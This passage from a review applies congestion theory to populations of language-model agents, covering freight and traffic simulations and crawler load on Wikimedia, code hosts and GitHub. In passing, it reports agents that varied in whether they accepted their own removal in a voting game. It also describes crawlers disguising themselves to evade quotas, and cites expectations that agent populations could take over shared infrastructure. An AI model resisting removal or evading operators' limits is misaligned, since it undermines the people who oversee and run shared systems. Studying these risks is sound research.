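Rosenthal's proof that agents reach an equilibrium assumes that they move only when they gain, and keep moving until nobody can gain. The agents that received the warning broke this assumption by staying on the crowded road for up to 100 rounds. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, groups of agents likewise underused resources even though they shared evidence that capacity had increased.

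A simulated freight market gives a more favourable picture. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, had 50 language-model agents choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three companies for its load. If the first had no capacity left, the load went to the second and then to the third. A company that received more requests than it could serve raised its price, according to

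new price = old price · [1 + 0.1 · (demand/capacity − 1)],

up to a fixed maximum.

On the first day, the three most popular companies received 79 percent of first choices on average, and a single company received up to 37 of the 50. By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if agents chose at random. In one run, the first day's favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. New companies without ratings got work because the established ones were full or expensive. But shippers paid more as first choices spread out, with the average price rising from 0.53 to 0.96.

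When Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price response to a fifth of its normal rate, the favourite company lost its lead more slowly but ended up in about the same position. They conclude that loads spread out mainly because full companies turned them away. Yet even at the slowest rate, a company with demand five times its capacity would raise its price by 8 percent a day, enough to triple it in about two weeks. Prices may therefore have mattered more than the comparison suggests.

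These agents probably adjusted better than those on the roads partly because a quoted price is fixed before the agent chooses. Travel time depends on what the others do that day, so an agent has to guess what its copies will decide. For the same reason, tolls announced in advance might steer language-model agents more reliably than traffic reports, but neither experiment tested that.

### Stable objectives

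To calculate an equilibrium, a theorist must know each agent's objective, and that objective must stay fixed. A language-model agent's objective comes partly from its instructions. In the votes on the shrinking lake, for example, one sentence about duty or self-interest greatly changed how often agents accepted their own removal. Willis and colleagues found that the word "collective" produced more selfish programs than "altruistic" did.

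An objective can stay fairly steady if the prompt states it clearly and doesn't change. Each freight agent had a priority, such as low cost or reliability. At the end of one run, agents that put cost first chose companies with an average price of 0.50, while those that put reliability first chose companies that averaged 1.48 and were about twice as reliable.

Unselfishness is easy to include in commons theory by changing users' payoffs, but patience is harder. Users in the overuse game can sustain an agreement if β is high enough, but that threshold doesn't apply to a language model whose choices between earlier and later rewards fit no single β. Researchers have to measure whether such agents sustain an agreement, and the result applies only to the language model and instructions tested.

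### What counts as a difference between agents

Theorists usually describe a mixed population as groups with different costs, preferences or sizes. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025), for example, divides the population into a finite number of groups, each with a fixed share of the total. The load on a route is the sum of its users from all groups. In Milchtaich's games, too, the same crowding can affect agents differently.

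Language-model agents can differ in model, prompt, memory and how long they reason, none of which is part of their payoffs. Two agents with the same payoffs can choose differently because they run on different models. Agents with different objectives can also make the same choice. The freight agents had five different priorities among them, but up to three-quarters wanted the same company on the first day.

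The experiments changed different things about the agents, with different results:

| What differs | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Naming tasks, Ballestero and colleagues | Agreement when trying to differ falls from 27% to 9% |
| **Model** | Splitting up targets, Yuan and colleagues | Under five of six other instructions, a Qwen and a Gemma agent beat two copies of either |
| **Persona** | Naming tasks, Ballestero and colleagues | No improvement in differing when the models already differ |
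| **Public message** | Two roads, Ezaki and colleagues | Trips take 64 minutes with 12 of 50 agents warned, 95 with all warned |
| **Model** | Freight market, Ezaki and colleagues | Top three's share is 41% instead of 46%, which could be chance |

Variety helped when it made agents prefer different options. In the freight market, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite company on the first day, so combining them did not spread demand. By the end of the month, the top three companies received 43 percent of first choices with GPT agents alone, 51 percent with Gemini alone and between 25 and 31 percent with Claude alone. With a mixed population they received 41 percent, about the average of the three, so mixing apparently had no additional effect.

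All 50 freight agents also used the same prompt template. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the mixture a weak test, because real companies would build their agents differently. They ran the mixture only five times, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Telling agents how much capacity each company had left worked much better. It cut the top three's share from 46 to 29 percent and roughly doubled what shippers gained from the market. The figures were updated during the day, so each agent could see how much capacity remained after earlier agents had chosen. Rosenthal's agents reach an equilibrium under similar conditions, moving one at a time and responding to the current load. The agents were still just as similar to one another, but they no longer had to guess what the others would do.

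Isolating the effect of diversity requires comparing identical and different models that learn in the same way. Below a capacity ratio of about 0.5, the identical models caused the most overloads of all Johnson's populations, so diversity helped even when capacity was scarce. Johnson nevertheless concludes that diversity and learning increase overload under scarcity, which seems to contradict the researchers who blame sameness. But he reaches that conclusion by comparing against agents that were given the right probability of asking in advance, and their success has little to do with being alike.

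Even when Johnson's agents had identical models, they were not interchangeable, because each had its own disposition to follow or defy its model's forecast. Ballestero and colleagues' copies differed only by chance, so the two studies don't vary the same thing.

Diversity can still raise the overload rate for a purely statistical reason. Suppose seven agents each ask half the time, so that average demand is 3.5:

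| | 2 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Overload if agents choose independently** | 77% | 6% |
| **Overload if all seven always choose alike** | 50% | 50% |

With two units, the identical agents overload the resource less often, but only because none of them ask for it in half the rounds and all seven ask in the other half. A study that counts overloads could rank this population above a varied one, even though the identical agents never use the resource successfully.

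### How far theory can stretch

Defenders of the classical models can point out that several of the failures were identified only by using them. Agents don't have to behave as the theory assumes to be compared with an equilibrium, and this comparison showed that the jam after the warning was a mistake but many of the overloads in the fixed-capacity game were not.

Theorists can also add new types of player. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) models a two-route network in which some players follow the crowd. Traffic remains as efficient as it would be without the herd if more than half of the players are rational, but becomes less efficient otherwise.

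Mixed groups of people and GPT agents roughly followed this pattern. People could balance traffic across the roads when agents made up as much as half of the group, but not when they made up three-quarters. The agents were trying to avoid the crowd, but the model requires only that they stayed together.

Theory can also handle some correlated choices. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it. A traffic light is the usual example. In the second version of the assistants' game, where both finish only one job if both press, a signal could tell one assistant, chosen at random, to press and the other to hold back. The one told to press finishes 8 jobs instead of 6, and the one told to hold back finishes 2 instead of 1, so both obey. They average 5 jobs each, compared with 3.3 if they randomize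 independently.

Theory of Scene works similarly, with the public role in place of the signal. But this concept does not cover the jam, because the drivers on the crowded road would gain by doing something else. Copies also cannot tell which of them should move when everyone gets the same message.

Models of bounded rationality allow for mistakes. In a common version, an agent chooses an option with a probability proportional to

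e^(λ · payoff),

where a λ of 0 means choosing at random and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Such an agent picks the better of two roads at least half the time. The warned agents picked it 4 percent of the time, so no value of λ from 0 upwards fits them.

Models in which people think only a few steps ahead can explain the first days after the warning, but not why the agents learned nothing from dozens of slow trips.

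A theorist could get around this by defining a separate type for every combination of model and message. That would fit all these results after the fact but predict very little, since even a paraphrase of the warning could change the outcome. The population's composition can also change abruptly. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* assumes that each group's share is fixed, but a provider that updates its model can change how every copy behaves on the same day.

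## Observations: AI traffic on shared infrastructure

The best-documented AI traffic outside the laboratory comes from crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Some collect text and images for training AI models. They put a heavy load on publicly accessible websites, and several site operators have described the effects.

### Crawlers at Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025. They attribute this growth largely to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models.

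Bots account for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. If both figures cover the same traffic, bots generate at least 3.4 times as much expensive traffic per page view as people do.

The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers, but pages that nobody has requested for a while have to come from a core data centre. If 1,000 people open the same ten articles, the core data centre may have to deliver only ten pages, whereas a crawler that reads 1,000 obscure articles can make it deliver all 1,000.

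This doesn't fit a standard congestion game, because the load depends on which pages visitors request as well as on how many visitors there are. Drivers do better if they spread out over several roads, but a cache works best when everybody requests the same page. Frequent edits reduce this advantage, because each one makes the cached copies out of date. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, use the example of Pope Leo XIV's election in May 2025. During such events, readers rush to an article while editors keep changing it.

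Crawlers can also contribute to an overload that they didn't trigger. After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a 90-minute video of one of his debates from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, until engineers rerouted the traffic. Mueller and colleagues say that Wikimedia can normally handle such surges, but that crawlers leave less room for them. For example, if a connection can carry 250 units, a news event that adds 120 would fit when everyday traffic is 100 but overload the connection when everyday traffic has grown to 150. Mueller and colleagues don't say how much of the shortage after Carter's death was due to crawlers.

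### Code hosts and small sites

Crawlers are a particular problem for websites that host software code, because these sites can display every past change to every file. A single command, git clone, copies a whole project, but according to Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, crawlers try to read every page, including each project's history and every way of filtering its list of reported problems.

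In September 2026, Konstantin Ryabitsev described the load scrapers put on git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, he says 14 processor cores are constantly busy just turning past changes into web pages. Scrapers use more processor time this way than all legitimate visitors use for everything, including copying whole projects.

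Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Pratt Institute reports that disguised bots made nearly a million requests a day, about 11 per second, to a database run by one of its research labs. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that took some small code-hosting sites offline as evidence that AI systems already degrade shared resources.

Crawler operators have little reason to choose the method that burdens the host least. In a reply to comments on the Wikimedia post, Mueller wrote that they probably want tools that work on any website, and that they also scrape content that Wikimedia already offers for bulk download. Like drivers on Pigou's narrow road, operators don't bear the delay they cause others. Their own delay may not matter much to them either, because a crawler can wait for a slow page that a person might give up on. Congestion therefore may not drive crawlers away as it would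 the users in a congestion game.

Even a single company may fail to account for the crowding it causes. Petrillo and Müller report that several teams in a large company may download the same data because the company has no overview of its traffic. Such a company behaves more like several separate users than like the sole owner in the theory.

### Overloaded capacity or a shrinking stock

Crawlers use up Wikipedia's server capacity, but only while they are running. They don't deplete its text, because copying an article doesn't remove it. Most of these cases are therefore overloads of a fixed capacity.

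But repeated overload can reduce capacity permanently. In *Thank you, AI* (January 2026), the developer kraxel announced that he would not rebuild his own code server because he didn't want to spend his spare time fighting scrapers. His projects are now hosted on GitHub and GitLab. Similarly, heavy use gradually lowered the reserve's capacity in the energy game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

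Wikipedia's volunteers are closer to a renewable stock. Petrillo and Müller describe a cycle in which some readers become contributors, whose work then attracts more readers. If people get Wikipedia's content from AI products and no longer visit the site, fewer will become contributors. Wikimedia is already planning for fewer visitors. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists the goal of keeping the decline in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December. That goal doesn't show that the number of contributors is close to collapse, or that AI products caused the decline. Reducing server load wouldn't prevent a loss of contributors, since a company could download everything without straining the servers and still keep readers away.

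Disguised crawlers make such a decline harder to detect. In May and June 2025, Wikipedia seemed to have many more visitors than usual, a large number from Brazil. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the Wikimedia Foundation later attributed much of the increase to bots that imitated human visitors. An operator that relied on the original figures could have wrongly concluded that its readership was growing.

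Storage fits neither commons nor congestion models well. Codeberg complains, in a passage Kissaki quotes on a forum, that some projects with a single developer and practically no users take up as much capacity as some of its largest community projects, or more. Part of that capacity is computing time for testing software, which becomes free again when the tests finish, but stored files take up space until somebody deletes them.

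### Tolls, quotas and membership rules

Operators have tried several remedies but have published few measurements of how well these work. DeVault (2025) explains in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut, another code host, installed a program called Anubis to protect parts of its service from aggressive crawlers. Anubis can make a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it opens a page. This takes almost no computing time for a person's browser, but a crawler that has to solve a new puzzle for every page does this work millions of times.

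Unlike the toll that theory recommends, the puzzle doesn't depend on how much a request burdens others. That burden is close to zero for a cached page on a quiet night and high for an obscure page during a surge in traffic. An operator could also spend the money from a toll on more servers, but the computing time used on puzzles is lost.

Wikimedia has relied more on quotas. In March 2026, it announced limits on requests through its APIs, the interfaces that programs use to fetch data. According to the announcement, reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), about 33 percent of these requests came from unidentified sources. The limit is low for anonymous programs and higher for identified ones. Bots approved by a volunteer community are exempt, and heavy users can pay for access through Wikimedia Enterprise.

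Rules of this kind resemble those of Ostrom's communities, but they work only if the operator can tell users apart. Some scrapers send their requests through residential proxies, which are ordinary household internet connections that relay traffic for someone else. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dr Strangebot* (2026), the summary of a talk for Wikimedia developers, calls these proxies a "novel challenge". Baptiste, in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, describes the same problem on the documentation site of OpenWrt, a router software project. He believes AI companies are responsible for the traffic, but the IP addresses alone can't prove it.

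A rate limit on each address does little against such a scraper. By sending only one request a minute from each of 100,000 addresses, it could make 144 million requests a day, enough to request every file in Wikimedia's media collection as of April 2025.

Quotas can also give operators a reason to hide their crawlers. Wikimedia at that time asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. Even if the average file were one megabyte, a bot that kept to this limit would need about 18 months to download the collection. In a comment on the post by Mueller and colleagues, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that Wikimedia had not offered a bulk download of these files for over a decade. A bulk download would use fewer resources on both sides, at least when operators are willing to use it.

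Quotas cause some problems for legitimate users. OpenRefine (2026), a data-cleaning tool project, encountered errors connected with Wikimedia's limits in April, which it has since resolved. Wikimedia previously advised bots not to log in, because anonymous requests are easier to serve from the cache. It now asks them to identify themselves, and accepts that this may make caching slightly less effective.

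Paid access is closer to a conventional toll. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows some scrapers. Wikimedia's plan for 2026–27 aims to move more commercial bots to the paid service and halve the time engineers spend fighting scrapers. Payment also raises a question of fairness that congestion theory doesn't address. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) accepts that the deals can be seen as cost recovery but objects that a few rich companies turn volunteers' work into proprietary AI models.

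Some code hosts have changed the rules for their own members. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* reports that Codeberg's members voted by 358 to 144 to bar projects built mostly from AI-generated code. SourceHut (2026) decided in August to change its terms of service after discussing limits on generative AI with its users. As in Ostrom's communities, the people bound by these rules helped make them. A vote can limit what members store on the site, but it doesn't directly affect crawlers run by outsiders.

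### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub provides the best evidence of load from agents that act for users. In October 2025, it began to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time. It said the main reason was the rapid growth of "agentic development workflows", in which AI agents help write and change software. Activity on the site peaked at 1.4 billion recorded changes in a month, but GitHub doesn't say how much of this came from agents.

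GitHub (2026) describes five incidents in its availability report for August. Three were overloads of its own systems, and two began with failures at suppliers:

| Date | What started the incident | Type |
|---|---|---|
| **6 August** | A software update briefly reduced capacity while servers were nearly full | Overload |
| **17 August** | Traffic reached a new peak | Overload |
| **20 August** | A supplier's database failed in one region | Supplier failure |
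| **26 August** | A burst of activity hit a database near its limit | Overload |
| **27 August** | A supplier had trouble running one AI model | Supplier failure |

Retries made the first two overloads worse. On 6 August, machines kept retrying jobs that were no longer valid, which prevented them from starting new ones. On 17 August, a programming error caused repeated login requests that slowed the recovery. These programs responded to failure by repeating their requests, whereas agents in a congestion game move away from a crowded resource.

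GitHub limited incoming work during the overload on 26 August. Its first limits were slightly too loose to protect the database, so it had to restore normal traffic slowly, checking the effect of each step. Restoring traffic this way is similar to using a low learning rate in the two-server game.

GitHub also reported that overload protection for Git, the system that stores the code, let it serve 6.4 percent more traffic. The time within which 95 percent of requests finished fell by 24 percent, and the longest delay fell by 78 percent. GitHub also moved 33 percent of jobs from a crowded group of servers to spare ones, which reduced peak processor use in part of the system from 98 to 80 percent. A central planner in a congestion game would do the same, without waiting for users to discover the free capacity. GitHub estimated that the move would give it three more months. If that means three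 months until use returns to 98 percent, the load is growing by about 7 percent a month.

In its August report, GitHub doesn't attribute any of the overloads to agents. It had described two other incidents in April. One was a software error, and the other was an overload that GitHub thought was probably a botnet attack. Agents may well have used up spare capacity before the August overloads, but GitHub's figures can't show how much.

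### What the traffic records leave open

Crawlers differ from the learning agents in the earlier experiments. They, or the people who run them, respond to blocks and limits, for example by changing addresses. But no operator shows that a crawler learned to avoid busy times or reacted to another crawler. Several crawlers overloading a site together isn't evidence that they interact strategically.

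An operator studying how agents affect one another would have to identify individual agents and observe how each one's requests change when the others' load changes. Wikimedia couldn't identify the source of a third of its API requests, and GitHub doesn't publish agent traffic separately. Operators also choose which figures to release, often while explaining an outage or justifying a new limit. Outside the laboratory, well-documented cases of agent populations competing for computing power or bookings are very rare, and none of these accounts isolates the effect of one agent's choices on another's.

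Some of this scarcity may reflect how companies use agents. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and suppliers of agents, and found that organizations often have several agents but rarely connect them on purpose. Agents working for different employees may still interact through a shared calendar, document or codebase, and some coding tools start several agents in parallel. Consumers' agents are also beginning to use companies' customer services.

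Reid and colleagues expect larger problems if many agents operate on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. Copies of one agent could fail together, faster than people could intervene, and populations of agents could take over shared infrastructure. These are expectations, not reports of incidents. They also expect that the organizations using the agents often could not prevent such failures alone and would depend on shared rules and infrastructure.
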